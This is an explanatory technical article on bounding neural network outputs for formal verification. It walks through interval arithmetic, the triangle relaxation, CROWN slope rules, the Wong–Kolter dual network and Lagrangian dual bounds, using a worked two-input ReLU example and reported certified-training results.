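# Optimized Relaxation Slopes and Lagrangian Dual Bounds for Neural Network Verification

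## What a verification bound is and how networks are relaxed

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given region. A typical requirement is that an image classifier gives the same answer when each pixel changes by at most some small amount. Testing cannot prove this, because the region contains infinitely many inputs and a network that passes on a large sample may still fail on others. A verifier instead covers the whole region at once, usually by computing a lower bound, which is a number guaranteed to be no larger than the network's smallest output there. Crude lower bounds take little compute. Several families of methods, all built on the same few constructions, start from a crude bound and tighten it step by step. They do this by adjusting either the slopes of lines that stand in for the network's nonlinear parts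 or the multipliers of a dual problem.

### Verification as minimization

The networks considered here alternate linear layers with ReLUs (rectified linear units). A linear layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants, and a ReLU then replaces each resulting value z with max(z, 0). *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) defines the general verification question as whether every input in a set X produces an output in a set Y.

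For most properties of interest this comes down to one number. If a classifier should prefer class i to class j, one can append a final linear layer that computes the score of i minus the score of j, and ask whether the result stays positive. A ten-class problem needs nine such questions, one for each rival class. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, treat any Boolean combination of linear inequalities on the output in the same way, by absorbing it into extra layers. With f for the extended network and a box for the input region (each input lies between a lower and an upper limit), the task is to find the sign of

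min f(x) over all x in the box.

A positive lower bound on this minimum proves the property. If f(x) is never below 0.01, for example, no input in the box violates it. A negative lower bound is inconclusive. If the bound is −0.20, the true minimum could be −0.10, in which case the property fails, or 0.05, in which case it holds and the bound is too loose to prove it. Refuting the property requires an input in the box with a negative output.

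Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if a property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. They call it complete if it also never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that doesn't exist. A method that only computes lower bounds is sound but incomplete. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so complete verifiers may need exponential time. Many of them use branch and bound, which splits the problem into subproblems and applies an incomplete method to each, so better lower bounds also help complete verifiers.

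LeCates and Wu (2026) note in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* that leading tools compute in floating-point arithmetic, so their soundness guarantees hold only up to rounding error.

### A network with two inputs

A network small enough to solve by hand makes the rest concrete. The inputs x1 and x2 each lie in [−1, 1]. Three hidden neurons receive

z1 = x1 + x2 − 0.5,
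z2 = x1 − x2 − 0.5,
z3 = x1 + 1,

and the output is

f = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) − 0.5·ReLU(z3) + 0.8.

The property to prove is that f stays positive.

Since z3 is never negative on the box, the third ReLU returns its input unchanged, and f simplifies to ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) − 0.5·x1 + 0.3. The sum of the two remaining ReLUs is at least 0 and at least z1 + z2, which equals 2·x1 − 1. For x1 up to 0.5, the first bound gives f ≥ 0.3 − 0.5·x1 ≥ 0.05. For x1 above 0.5, the second gives f ≥ 1.5·x1 − 0.7 > 0.05. At the point (0.5, 0), both z1 and z2 are zero and f is exactly 0.05. The true minimum is therefore 0.05, and the property holds by a small margin.

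Interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network one operation at a time, is the way to look for a proof that needs the least computation. Both z1 and z2 range over [−2.5, 1.5], so their ReLUs range over [0, 1.5]. The third neuron ranges over [0, 2]. Taking the worst end of each range gives a lower bound of 0 + 0 − 0.5·2 + 0.8 = −0.20, which is negative and so proves nothing. The calculation combines values that cannot occur together. ReLU(z3) reaches 2 only at x1 = 1, where z1 + z2 = 1, so the first two ReLUs cannot both be 0.

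### Intermediate bounds and the triangle

Limits such as −2.5 and 1.5 are intermediate bounds, the lower and upper limits l and u on the value entering each hidden neuron. The verifier computes them before it bounds the output. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is on throughout the box and ReLU(z) = z. If u ≤ 0, it is off throughout the box and ReLU(z) = 0. In both cases the neuron is stable, and the verifier can represent it exactly as a linear function. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. In the example, the first two neurons are unstable and the third is stable.

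All the difficulty sits in the unstable neurons, because the graph of ReLU between l and u has a kink and the set of points on it is not convex. The standard remedy is to allow a slightly larger set that is convex. Write h for the neuron's output. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaced the equation h = max(z, 0) by three linear inequalities:

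h ≥ 0,
h ≥ z,
h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

Together they bound a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), called the triangle relaxation. It contains every point the real neuron can produce, plus some it cannot. For the first neuron of the example, the upper line is 0.375·(z1 + 2.5), so at z1 = 0, where the real output is 0, the triangle allows any value up to 0.9375. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, point out that no smaller convex set contains every point a single ReLU can produce, considered on its own. The triangle's area is u·|l|/2, so loose intermediate bounds enlarge it. They also make some stable neurons look unstable.

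For a neuron in the first hidden layer, interval arithmetic gives exact limits, since z is a linear function of the inputs. In deeper layers, it overestimates the neuron's range. The verifier can get tighter limits by treating each hidden neuron as the output and bounding it from both sides, which means solving two bounding problems per neuron. De Palma and colleagues observe that this can become the bottleneck of the computation. The usual compromise is to use a fast method for the intermediate bounds and a slower one for the final output.

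Even exact limits for each neuron lose information, because they describe the neurons one at a time. In the example, the ranges of z1 and z2 allow z1 = z2 = 1.5, but no input produces that pair. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this geometric loss. It is worse when the input region is a ball than when it is a box, because the corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

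### The LP bound

Replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle relaxation leaves a linear program, which minimizes a linear objective under linear constraints. The LP bound is the optimum of this program with the intermediate bounds held fixed. Because the relaxation only enlarges the feasible set, the LP bound is a valid lower bound on the true minimum.

On the two-input example, the LP bound happens to equal the exact answer, 0.05. Both unstable neurons enter f with positive weight, so the minimization pushes each h down to the lower edges of its triangle, where h = max(z, 0) and the relaxation is exact. If f had contained −ReLU(z1), the minimization would have pushed h up to the slanted upper edge, where h can be as large as 0.9375 when the neuron's real output is zero.

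The LP bound is slow to compute because the program has a variable for every neuron and general-purpose linear programming solvers run poorly on graphics processors. In 2019, Salman and colleagues solved these programs to optimality for a set of modest-sized image classifiers, including one program for each limit on each hidden neuron. This took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. Leading verifiers have since replaced this approach with bound propagation on graphics processors. The basic operation of bound propagation is the backward pass.

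### One backward pass with fixed lines

A backward pass gives up part of the triangle in exchange for speed. It keeps a single line below each unstable ReLU and a single line above it:

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The number α is the slope of the lower line, which passes through the origin. Any α in [0, 1] gives a valid lower bound on the ReLU, because αz is at most 0 when z is negative and at most z when z is positive.

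The pass starts at the output, where f is a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs plus a constant. If a ReLU has positive weight, the verifier substitutes the lower line, since underestimating the ReLU underestimates f. If the weight is negative, it substitutes the upper line. Stable neurons are already linear, so they need no line. The result is a linear function of the values entering the last hidden layer. Those values are linear in the previous layer's outputs, so the verifier rewrites the function in terms of those outputs and repeats the substitution until only the network's inputs remain.

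At that point the bound has the form a·x + c, and minimizing it over a box requires no solver, because each input can be set to whichever end of its range makes its term smaller. If the box has centre x̂ and half-widths d, the minimum is a·x̂ + c minus the sum of |a_i|·d_i. The minimum over a ball in another norm has a similar closed form.

The example has one hidden layer, so one substitution is enough. Both unstable neurons have positive weight and receive lower lines with slopes α1 and α2:

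f ≥ α1·(x1 + x2 − 0.5) + α2·(x1 − x2 − 0.5) − 0.5·(x1 + 1) + 0.8.

Collecting terms turns the right-hand side into

(α1 + α2 − 0.5)·x1 + (α1 − α2)·x2 + 0.3 − 0.5·(α1 + α2).

Each input ranges over [−1, 1], so each coefficient costs its absolute value, and the lower bound as a function of the slopes is

0.3 − |α1 + α2 − 0.5| − |α1 − α2| − 0.5·(α1 + α2).

Every choice of the two slopes yields a valid bound, but some choices give much looser bounds than others. Slopes (1, 1) give −2.20, which is far worse than interval arithmetic.

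### Two rules for choosing the slope

The older rule sets α = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. Wong and Kolter (2018) used this slope in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, and Fast-Lin, a contemporary method, also used it. Giving both lines the same slope simplifies the computation, because the sign of a neuron's weight then affects only the constant term of the pass and not its coefficients, and the entire pass becomes a linear operation.

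CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, dropped the requirement that the lines be parallel. For ReLU, it sets the lower line's slope α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise. This choice minimizes the area between the ReLU and the line α·z over [l, u], which is (α·l² + (1 − α)·u²)/2. The area is linear in α, so its minimum is at α = 0 or α = 1, depending on whether u or |l| is larger. For the first two neurons of the example, the area is 1.125 with slope 0, 1.875 with the parallel slope, and 3.125 with slope 1.

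| Slopes (α1, α2) | Linear function below f | Lower bound | Where it is reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), CROWN's rule | −0.5·x1 + 0.3 | −0.20 | x1 = 1 |
| (0.375, 0.375), parallel lines | 0.25·x1 − 0.075 | −0.325 | x1 = −1 |
| (1, 1) | 1.5·x1 − 0.7 | −2.20 | x1 = −1 |

CROWN's rule gives a better bound here than the parallel lines, but it only matches interval arithmetic, and the property remains unproved. With slopes (0, 0), the linear function reaches its minimum at x1 = 1. The real network never outputs less than 0.8 there, because at least one of the two neurons that the lines replace with zero is active. The rule chose each slope from that neuron's l and u alone, so it didn't account for the −0.5·x1 term elsewhere in the network, which a positive slope would have offset.

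The rule was still a clear advance for its time in larger networks. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 classifier (small colour images in ten classes) with 1,024 neurons per layer, Zhang and colleagues reported in 2018 that the average perturbation size CROWN could certify was 26% larger than Fast-Lin's under all three norms they tried. CROWN took less than twice as long to run. For a network with m layers of n neurons and n outputs, the full procedure, including a backward pass for the intermediate bounds of each layer, takes time of order m²·n³. Fixed slopes are no longer the state of the art. According to LeCates and Wu, the top two tools in the past two editions of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, are built on alpha-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes.

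### Lagrange multipliers and weak duality

Lower bounds also arise in a way that at first seems to have nothing to do with drawing lines under a ReLU. Consider minimizing x² subject to x ≥ 1. The answer is plainly 1. Suppose, though, that the constraint were awkward to handle. One can drop it and charge for breaking it, minimizing

x² + λ·(1 − x)

over all real x, where λ ≥ 0 is a price per unit of violation. The price λ is a Lagrange multiplier, or dual variable. The minimum falls at x = λ/2 and equals λ − λ²/4. A price of 0 gives 0, a price of 1 gives 0.75, and a price of 2 gives 1, the exact answer. A price of 5 overdoes it and gives −1.25.

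None of these values exceeds 1, for a reason that holds generally. At any x that satisfies the constraint, 1 − x is zero or negative, so the added term λ(1 − x) cannot increase the objective. Minimizing over every x, including those that break the constraint, cannot increase the minimum either. The result is therefore a lower bound on the constrained minimum for every λ ≥ 0. This is weak duality, and Boyd and Vandenberghe stress in *Convex Optimization* that it holds whether or not the problem is convex. The same argument applies to an equality constraint, except that the multiplier may have either sign.

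When the problem is convex, the best multiplier usually closes the gap completely, as λ = 2 did above. Without convexity, a gap can remain. For example, the minimum of −x² on the interval [0, 2], subject to x ≤ 1, is −1. With multiplier λ, the relaxed minimum is the smaller of −λ and λ − 4. This is a valid lower bound, but its highest value, at λ = 2, is only −2.

Verification fits this pattern, with the layers of the network as the constraints. Each layer's equations tie its values to those of the layer before, and a verifier can add their violations, weighted by multipliers, to the objective instead of enforcing them. Salman and colleagues proved that when a backward pass with fixed lines runs through the relaxed network, the coefficients it carries from output to input are, up to sign, an admissible set of multipliers, and the number it returns is the dual objective at those multipliers.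 Wong and Kolter relied on the same fact when they fixed their slopes at u/(u − l), since any other slopes in [0, 1] would also have given a valid bound. In the two-input example, CROWN's rule evaluates the dual only at slopes (0, 0), which gives a bound 0.25 below the LP bound.

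## The Wong–Kolter dual network

Weak duality lets a verifier get a valid lower bound without a linear programming solver if it can find reasonable multipliers for the triangle linear program with little computation. Wong and Kolter showed that one pass from output to input through a slightly modified copy of the network finds them.

### One multiplier per constraint

Let z_i be the values entering layer i and h_i the values leaving it, with h_0 = x. The output f is the single number z_n, and each input lies within ε of a centre x̂. The linear program for the LP bound minimizes z_n subject to the layer equations, the input limits and three inequalities for each unstable neuron, with no inequalities needed for stable neurons.

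The input limits can stay as they are, since minimizing over a box is easy. The other constraints each receive a multiplier:

| Constraint | Rewritten | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| layer equation | z_i − W_i·h_{i−1} − b_i = 0 | ν_i, either sign |
| h ≥ 0 | −h ≤ 0 | μ ≥ 0 |
| h ≥ z | z − h ≤ 0 | τ ≥ 0 |
| upper line | (u − l)·h − u·z + u·l ≤ 0 | λ ≥ 0 |

Adding the priced constraints to z_n gives the Lagrangian. Take one unstable neuron. Let ν be the multiplier on the equation that defines its z, and let ν̂ be the sum of the next layer's multipliers, each times the weight that connects it to this neuron. In matrix form, ν̂_i = W_{i+1}ᵀ·ν_{i+1}. The part of the Lagrangian that involves this neuron is

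h·[(u − l)·λ − μ − τ − ν̂] + z·[ν + τ − u·λ] + u·l·λ.

Since the constraints on h and z are now only priced, both variables can take any value. If either bracket differs from zero, the minimization runs off to minus infinity and the bound is worthless. Useful multipliers therefore satisfy two stationarity conditions:

(u − l)·λ − μ − τ = ν̂,
ν = u·λ − τ.

Wong and Kolter's printed proof has μ in place of τ in the condition for ν. This looks like a mistake, because μ is the multiplier for the constraint h ≥ 0, which does not contain z. The substitution does not affect their final formulas.

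The remaining step uses complementarity, which means that a constraint with a positive multiplier holds with equality at the optimum. The upper line meets the lower lines only at the triangle's outer corners, where z equals l or u. If z lies strictly between these limits, the point (z, h) cannot be on both the upper line and a lower line, so either λ is zero or both μ and τ are. If z equals a limit, λ can be positive together with μ at z = l or τ at z = u. Ignoring that case can loosen the bound, but the bound stays valid because the remaining multipliers are still admissible.

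The solution then depends on the sign of ν̂. If ν̂ is positive, then λ = ν̂/(u − l), μ = τ = 0, and ν = ν̂·u/(u − l). If ν̂ is negative, then λ = 0 and μ + τ = |ν̂|, but the conditions don't determine how this sum is split between μ and τ. If α is the share that goes to τ, then τ = α·|ν̂| and ν = −τ = α·ν̂.

This α is the slope of the lower line in the backward pass. Adding α times the inequality h ≥ z to (1 − α) times h ≥ 0 gives h ≥ α·z.

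Both shares of a split can be positive only if both lower lines are tight, which happens only at z = 0. Wong and Kolter expected this to be relatively rare. In the two-input example it happens at both unstable neurons, because z1 = z2 = 0 at the LP optimum (0.5, 0).

### A network that runs backwards

Stationarity in the output z_n gives ν_n = −1, and the rest follows layer by layer:

ν̂_i = W_{i+1}ᵀ·ν_{i+1},
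ν_i = ν̂_i for a neuron that is always on,
ν_i = 0 for a neuron that is always off,
ν_i = ν̂_i·u/(u − l) for an unstable neuron with ν̂_i ≥ 0,
ν_i = α·ν̂_i for an unstable neuron with ν̂_i < 0.

These equations describe a neural network whose input is −1 and whose weight matrices are those of the original, transposed and in reverse order. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in training, also multiplies by the transposed weights in reverse order, and it passes or blocks each value depending on whether the neuron is on. The dual network differs from backpropagation only at the unstable neurons, where the unit resembles a leaky ReLU (an activation with a small slope for negative values instead of zero). Its slope is u/(u − l) for positive values and α for negative values, and the verifier may choose α between 0 and 1 separately for each unstable neuron.

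Liu and colleagues derive the same network by dynamic programming, the layer-by-layer method used in optimal control. In their derivation, the ν_i are, up to sign, the coefficients of the backward pass.

### The dual objective

Once the brackets vanish, only constants and the input remain in the Lagrangian. Minimizing over the box then gives the lower bound

J = −Σ ν_i·b_i − x̂·ν̂_0 − ε·‖ν̂_0‖₁ + Σ l·max(ν, 0).

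The first sum adds the constants b_i over the layers, each weighted by its multiplier. The term −x̂·ν̂_0 is the value of the linear bound's input part at the centre of the box. The third term is the reduction due to the perturbation, where ‖ν̂_0‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the input coefficients.

The last sum runs over unstable neurons and comes from the upper line, which has a positive intercept, −u·l/(u − l). Where the bound uses the upper line for a neuron, it adds l·ν to the sum, which is negative. Where it uses a lower line, it adds nothing, because all lower lines pass through the origin. The lower line's slope still matters, because it changes the ν passed to earlier layers.

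In the two-input example, ν̂ is −1 at both unstable neurons and 0.5 at the stable third neuron. With l = −2.5 and u = 1.5, the slope u/(u − l) is 0.375, so the unstable neurons pass on −0.375 each and the third passes on 0.5. The coefficients ν̂_0 are −0.25 for x1 and 0 for x2. The constants sum to −0.075, the centre contributes 0, and the perturbation subtracts 0.25. No neuron uses its upper line, so J = −0.075 − 0.25 = −0.325. This matches the backward pass with parallel lines and is looser than CROWN's −0.20.

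### Why the slope is u/(u − l)

Wong and Kolter set α = u/(u − l), the parallel-line slope, everywhere instead of searching for the best α. This makes the leaky units linear and the backward pass a product of matrices.

They also offered a second justification, from conjugate functions. The conjugate of a function g is g*(y) = max over x of (y·x − g(x)), and it lets one keep a neuron's pair (z, h) inside its triangle instead of pricing the three edges separately. The neuron then contributes to the dual bound the minimum of ν·z − ν̂·h over the triangle. A linear function on a triangle is smallest at a corner, so the contribution is the smallest of three numbers:

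0 at (0, 0), l·ν at (l, 0), and u·(ν − ν̂) at (u, u).

When ν̂ is positive, the contribution is largest where the last two numbers are equal, at ν = ν̂·u/(u − l). Its value there is l·ν, the same penalty as in J, which supports the construction.

For negative ν̂, the contribution is exactly 0 for every α between 0 and 1, because l·ν and u·(ν − ν̂) are both zero or positive when ν = α·ν̂. Wong and Kolter concluded instead that u/(u − l) is the largest α that doesn't loosen the bound. The extra term they had in mind for steeper slopes does exist, but it appears in a quantity that stays below zero, so the corner at the origin determines the contribution. Their argument shows that the fixed slope is admissible and gives the same dual problem by another route, but it doesn't show that this slope is the tightest. The example's −0.325 confirms that it isn't.

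*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) rederives the dual network from conjugate functions, one layer type at a time, which extends it to networks with skip connections. The paper presents the linear units as giving up tightness for speed, which seems the better justification for using them.

### Intermediate bounds from the same pass

Wong and Kolter computed the bounds l and u for every hidden neuron with the same construction, treating each neuron in turn as the output. The first layer's exact bounds determine which of its neurons are unstable and what their slopes are. A backward pass from the second layer needs only this information to compute that layer's bounds, and the procedure repeats for each later layer.

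The fixed slope saves computation in two ways. Linear passes started from +1 and −1 return the same numbers with opposite signs, so one pass gives both l and u. When the procedure moves one layer deeper, it multiplies the existing matrices by one more factor instead of starting again.

Most of the computation goes into the nonlinear terms of J. Computing a sum of absolute values requires every coefficient explicitly, so the procedure must pass one vector through the network for each input dimension and one for each unstable neuron. In the worst case, the computation grows with the square of the number of hidden units. Wong and Kolter described this as the part of their approach that scales worst, and as completely infeasible for ImageNet-sized images.

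The tighter limits partly make up for that drawback. On a small random network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons and a radius of 0.05, the true range of the first output was [1.81, 1.85], and the triangle relaxation closely approximated it. Simple layer-by-layer ranges, similar to interval arithmetic, gave [−11.68, 13.47]. The triangle relaxation also became much weaker at larger radii, as more neurons became unstable.

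### Training against the bound

Wong and Kolter's main purpose was training. The bound is often too loose to verify a network that has already been trained, but because it is differentiable in the weights, training can produce a network on which it is tight. For each training image they computed J once per rival class, which gives a guaranteed lower bound on the true class's lead over that rival. They then fed the negatives of these bounds to the usual classification loss in place of the network's scores. The resulting loss is never smaller than the worst loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. Minimizing it by gradient descent, with gradients also passing through the intermediate bounds, pushes the network towards provable robustness.

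A test image has a certificate if the network classifies it correctly and all the bounds are positive. The share of images without one is an upper limit on the error rate under any attack of the given size. The 2018 results were:

| Data | Radius | Test error | Error under attack | Guaranteed bound | Same bound, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% | 100% |
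| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.1 | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% | 100% |
| HAR (phone sensor data) | 0.05 | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% | 81.56% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.01 | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% | 100% |

The attack is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss and projects it back into the box. The SVHN figures above come from the paper's results table, but its running text gives 34.52% under attack and a bound of 42.09%.

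On MNIST, the only other guarantee Wong and Kolter knew of was 35%. Their classifier was a small convolutional network that trained for 100 epochs in about five hours on one graphics card. This took between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. With some random initializations, training failed to converge unless the radius started at 0.05 and grew to 0.1 over the first half of the run.

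Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, ran an exact verifier on the released network and found a true worst-case error of 4.38%. The 5.82% bound was therefore 1.44 percentage points too high, because it failed to certify some robust images. The error found by the attack was 0.27 points too low, because the attack missed some vulnerable ones.

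The bound came this close largely because training had removed most of the instability. Tjeng and colleagues counted an average of 121 possibly unstable neurons per image, out of 4,804. A network of the same architecture, trained on adversarial examples instead of on the bound, had 546. Similarly, when Wong and Kolter solved the linear program exactly for comparison, they found that the dual bound was extremely tight on the robustly trained network and much looser on random and ordinarily trained ones.

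A tight bound doesn't imply a good classifier, though. On the HAR data at radius 1, the test error, the error under attack and the guaranteed bound were all 81.80%.

On networks not trained for certification, the method certifies much smaller radii than the true ones. Tjeng and colleagues compared several fast bounds, including Wong and Kolter's, with the exact answer on small MNIST networks. Even the best bound certified less than half of the true safe radius in the maximum norm. The fixed slope is probably not the main cause. When Salman and colleagues computed LP bounds for a range of normally and robustly trained networks, the certified radius was only slightly larger than Wong and Kolter's, while the smallest perturbation found by an attack was 1.5 to 5 times larger. Most of the gap on those networks therefore came from the triangle relaxation or from the attack's failure to find smaller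 perturbations.

### After 2018

Memory was the immediate obstacle to computing Wong and Kolter's certificates. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) describes an attempt to track them while an MNIST network trained. The certificates were infeasible to compute at radii 0.2 and 0.3, and at 0.1 they became feasible only from epoch 32 of robust training. This is consistent with memory use that depends on the number of unstable neurons.

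Wong and colleagues reduced the computation with random projections. They multiplied the large coefficient matrix by a few dozen random vectors with entries from the Cauchy distribution, and used the median absolute value of the products to estimate the sum of absolute values. The computation then grows linearly with network size. Because this is only an estimate, they used it for training and computed the exact bound at test time. On the original MNIST architecture, ten projections were enough to match exact training, and each epoch took under a minute and less than 700 MB of memory.

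A larger network brought the guaranteed MNIST error down to 3.67%. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, a residual network with over 100,000 hidden units reached a guaranteed error of 46.11%, where the previous best was 80%. A cascade, in which each new network handles only the images that its predecessors could not certify, reached 36.41%, with an ordinary test error of 35.93%. Wong and colleagues also noticed that the loss over-regularizes so much that many filters become exactly zero.

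Training against interval arithmetic, the loosest bound of all, then overtook training against dual bounds. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained the main methods under equal conditions and certified the results with branch and bound. The best guaranteed error was 1.48% on MNIST at radius 0.1 and 35.59% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. The CIFAR-10 result was less than a point better than the 2018 cascade's, but the network's ordinary test error was 21.18%, compared with 35.93% for the cascade. These figures are somewhat optimistic. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) found that the field commonly tunes its settings on the test set, and that tuning on separate data always gave worse results. They also found only marginal progress at larger radii since interval training began.

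Mao and colleagues report that training with tighter relaxations often gives worse networks, which is surprising. They cite work that attributes this to the loss surface, which is less smooth under tight relaxations, sometimes discontinuous, and more sensitive to small changes in the weights. Interval training also adapts the network to interval bounds, much as Wong and Kolter's training adapted it to their dual bound.

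Training and verification, the two uses of the 2018 work, now rely on different bounds. Wong and Kolter's loss, a classification loss computed on guaranteed margins, is still the basis of certified training, but the margins are now computed with interval bounds. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), branch-and-bound verifiers still use tighter bounds, and the more effective ones work in the dual space. Kaulen and colleagues trained networks with interval bounds and certified them with alpha-beta-CROWN, a verifier that adjusts the slopes Wong and Kolter had fixed.

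## Lagrangian relaxation and bounds that hold at any stopping point

Wong and Kolter's multipliers give a useful bound only if they satisfy the two stationarity conditions exactly; otherwise the bound is minus infinity. In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) removed this restriction by putting multipliers directly on the network's equations, including those for the activation functions, and keeping the intermediate bounds as hard limits on every variable. Any multipliers then give a finite lower bound on the output, so an optimizer can start from any values and stop at any time. Dvijotham and colleagues call such a method anytime.

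### Pricing the network's own equations

As before, z_k holds the values entering hidden layer k, h_k holds the values leaving it, and h_0 is the input x. Each hidden layer obeys two sets of equations, z_k = W_k·h_{k−1} + b_k and h_k = ReLU(z_k). Multipliers μ_k price violations of the linear equations, and multipliers λ_k price violations of the ReLU equations. Both may have either sign. The relaxed problem is

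d(μ, λ) = min [ W_n·h_{n−1} + b_n + Σ μ_k·(z_k − W_k·h_{k−1} − b_k) + Σ λ_k·(h_k − ReLU(z_k)) ],

where x ranges over the input region, z_k over [l_k, u_k] and h_k over [ReLU(l_k), ReLU(u_k)]. This form follows De Palma and colleagues, who write it as a lower bound on a minimum. Dvijotham and colleagues bound a maximum from above, which flips the signs.

The priced equations were all that tied one layer to the next. Without them, the minimization splits into separate pieces:

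| Variable | Quantity to minimize | Range |
|---|---|---|
| input x | −(W_1ᵀ·μ_1)·x | input region |
| h_k | (λ_k − W_{k+1}ᵀ·μ_{k+1})·h_k | [ReLU(l_k), ReLU(u_k)] |
| z_k | μ_k·z_k − λ_k·ReLU(z_k) | [l_k, u_k] |

The sum also includes the constant b_n − Σ μ_k·b_k, with μ_n = −1 at the output. The pieces for h and z split further into one problem per neuron. The h problems are linear, so each is minimized at one end of that h's range. The input problem has a closed-form solution when the input region is a box, and the method works for any region over which linear functions are easy to minimize. Dvijotham and colleagues give the example of an attacker who may change at most k inputs, each by a limited amount.

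For an unstable ReLU, the function μ·z − λ·ReLU(z) is linear on each side of zero, so its minimum lies at l, 0 or u. The verifier takes the smallest of μ·l, 0 and (μ − λ)·u. For a stable neuron, it compares only the values at l and u.

Smooth activations need slightly more work. Take the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), whose derivative is σ(z)·(1 − σ(z)) and never exceeds 1/4. Setting the derivative of μ·z − λ·σ(z) to zero gives

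σ(z) = (1 ± √(1 − 4μ/λ))/2,

which has solutions only when μ/λ lies between 0 and 1/4. The inverse of the sigmoid, log(t/(1 − t)), turns these two values of σ into values of z. The minimum is at one of them, if they lie inside the range, or at an end of the range. With μ = 0.1, λ = 1 and the range [−5, 5], the function is −0.507 at −5, −0.319 at −2.06, −0.681 at 2.06 and −0.493 at 5, so the minimum is −0.681.

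For activations without a closed form, the verifier can split [l, u] into short intervals, minimize μ·z and −λ·σ(z) separately on each, add the two minima, and take the smallest sum over all intervals. This bound never exceeds the true minimum and approaches it as the intervals shrink.

### The two-input example

The example network has f = h1 + h2 − 0.5·h3 + 0.8, with z1 and z2 in [−2.5, 1.5] and z3 in [0, 2]. Three choices of multipliers give these totals:

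| μ | λ | Constants | Input | h terms | z terms | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.20 |
| (−0.25, −0.25, 0.5) | (−1, −1, 0.5) | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| (−0.25, −0.25, 0.5) | (−1.1, −1, 0.5) | 0.05 | 0 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.10 |

With all multipliers at zero, nothing connects the layers and the result is the interval bound. In the middle row, each h and each input has coefficient zero. For the first neuron, the candidate values are 0.625 at z1 = −2.5, 0 at z1 = 0 and 1.125 at z1 = 1.5, so the minimum is 0. The total is 0.05, which equals the network's true minimum and proves the property.

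In the last row, λ1 has moved slightly too far. The coefficient of h1 becomes −0.1, and the minimization sets h1 to 1.5, which lowers the bound by 0.15 to −0.10. This bound is worse but still valid. In the other direction, any λ1 from −1 to −0.25 gives a bound of 0.05.

Supergradient ascent, which is gradient ascent for concave functions with kinks, can find such multipliers. Evaluating d also gives the step direction, because the supergradient is the amount by which each equation is off at the minimizing values. At zero multipliers, the minimization sets h3 to 2 and leaves z3 free. If the solver returns z3 = 0, the equation h3 = ReLU(z3) is off by 2, and the step raises λ3 towards the required 0.5.

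### Why every choice of multipliers is valid

For any input x in the region, running the network gives values of z and h that satisfy every equation, so every term with a multiplier is zero and the expression inside the minimum equals f(x). These values also lie within the intermediate bounds, so they are among the candidates over which d minimizes, and d(μ, λ) ≤ f(x). Since this holds for every x in the region, d(μ, λ) is a lower bound on the network's minimum there for any choice of multipliers.

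The maximization over multipliers is also a convex problem. For fixed x, z and h, the expression is affine in μ and λ. Since d is a minimum of such functions, it is concave. It therefore has no local maxima below its global one, and supergradient ascent with suitably shrinking steps approaches the best value. Because μ and λ are unconstrained, the steps need no projection.

Wong and Kolter's problem constrains its multipliers because it puts no limits on h and z. Their condition ν̂_i = W_{i+1}ᵀ·ν_{i+1} corresponds to λ_k = W_{k+1}ᵀ·μ_{k+1} here, which makes the coefficient of every h zero. In the last row of the table, λ1 breaks the condition by 0.1. The bound would be minus infinity if h1 were unlimited, but with h1 limited to 1.5, it loses 0.15.

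Their backward pass meets the conditions automatically, but in a deeper network it multiplies slopes from different layers together, so the bound is no longer concave in the slopes. Dvijotham and colleagues avoid this but must search a larger space, with two multipliers for every hidden neuron. Much of that space is unnecessary. De Palma and colleagues later used a different dual, Lagrangian decomposition, which gives a bound at least as tight from any point the optimizer reaches.

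### The optimum for ReLU networks is the LP bound

Dvijotham and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks the best value of d equals the LP bound exactly, even though the Lagrangian relaxation starts from the true ReLU equations and does not use the triangle relaxation.

The problem for one neuron minimizes the linear function μ·z − λ·s over the points (z, s) on the ReLU's graph. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, which for an unstable ReLU is the triangle whose corners are the three points the verifier compares. Replacing the graph with the triangle therefore leaves d unchanged for every choice of multipliers, so d is also a dual of the linear program. The best value of d equals that program's optimum because linear programs have no duality gap. This program also keeps the limits l ≤ z ≤ u on stable neurons, which can make it slightly tighter than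 a version without them.

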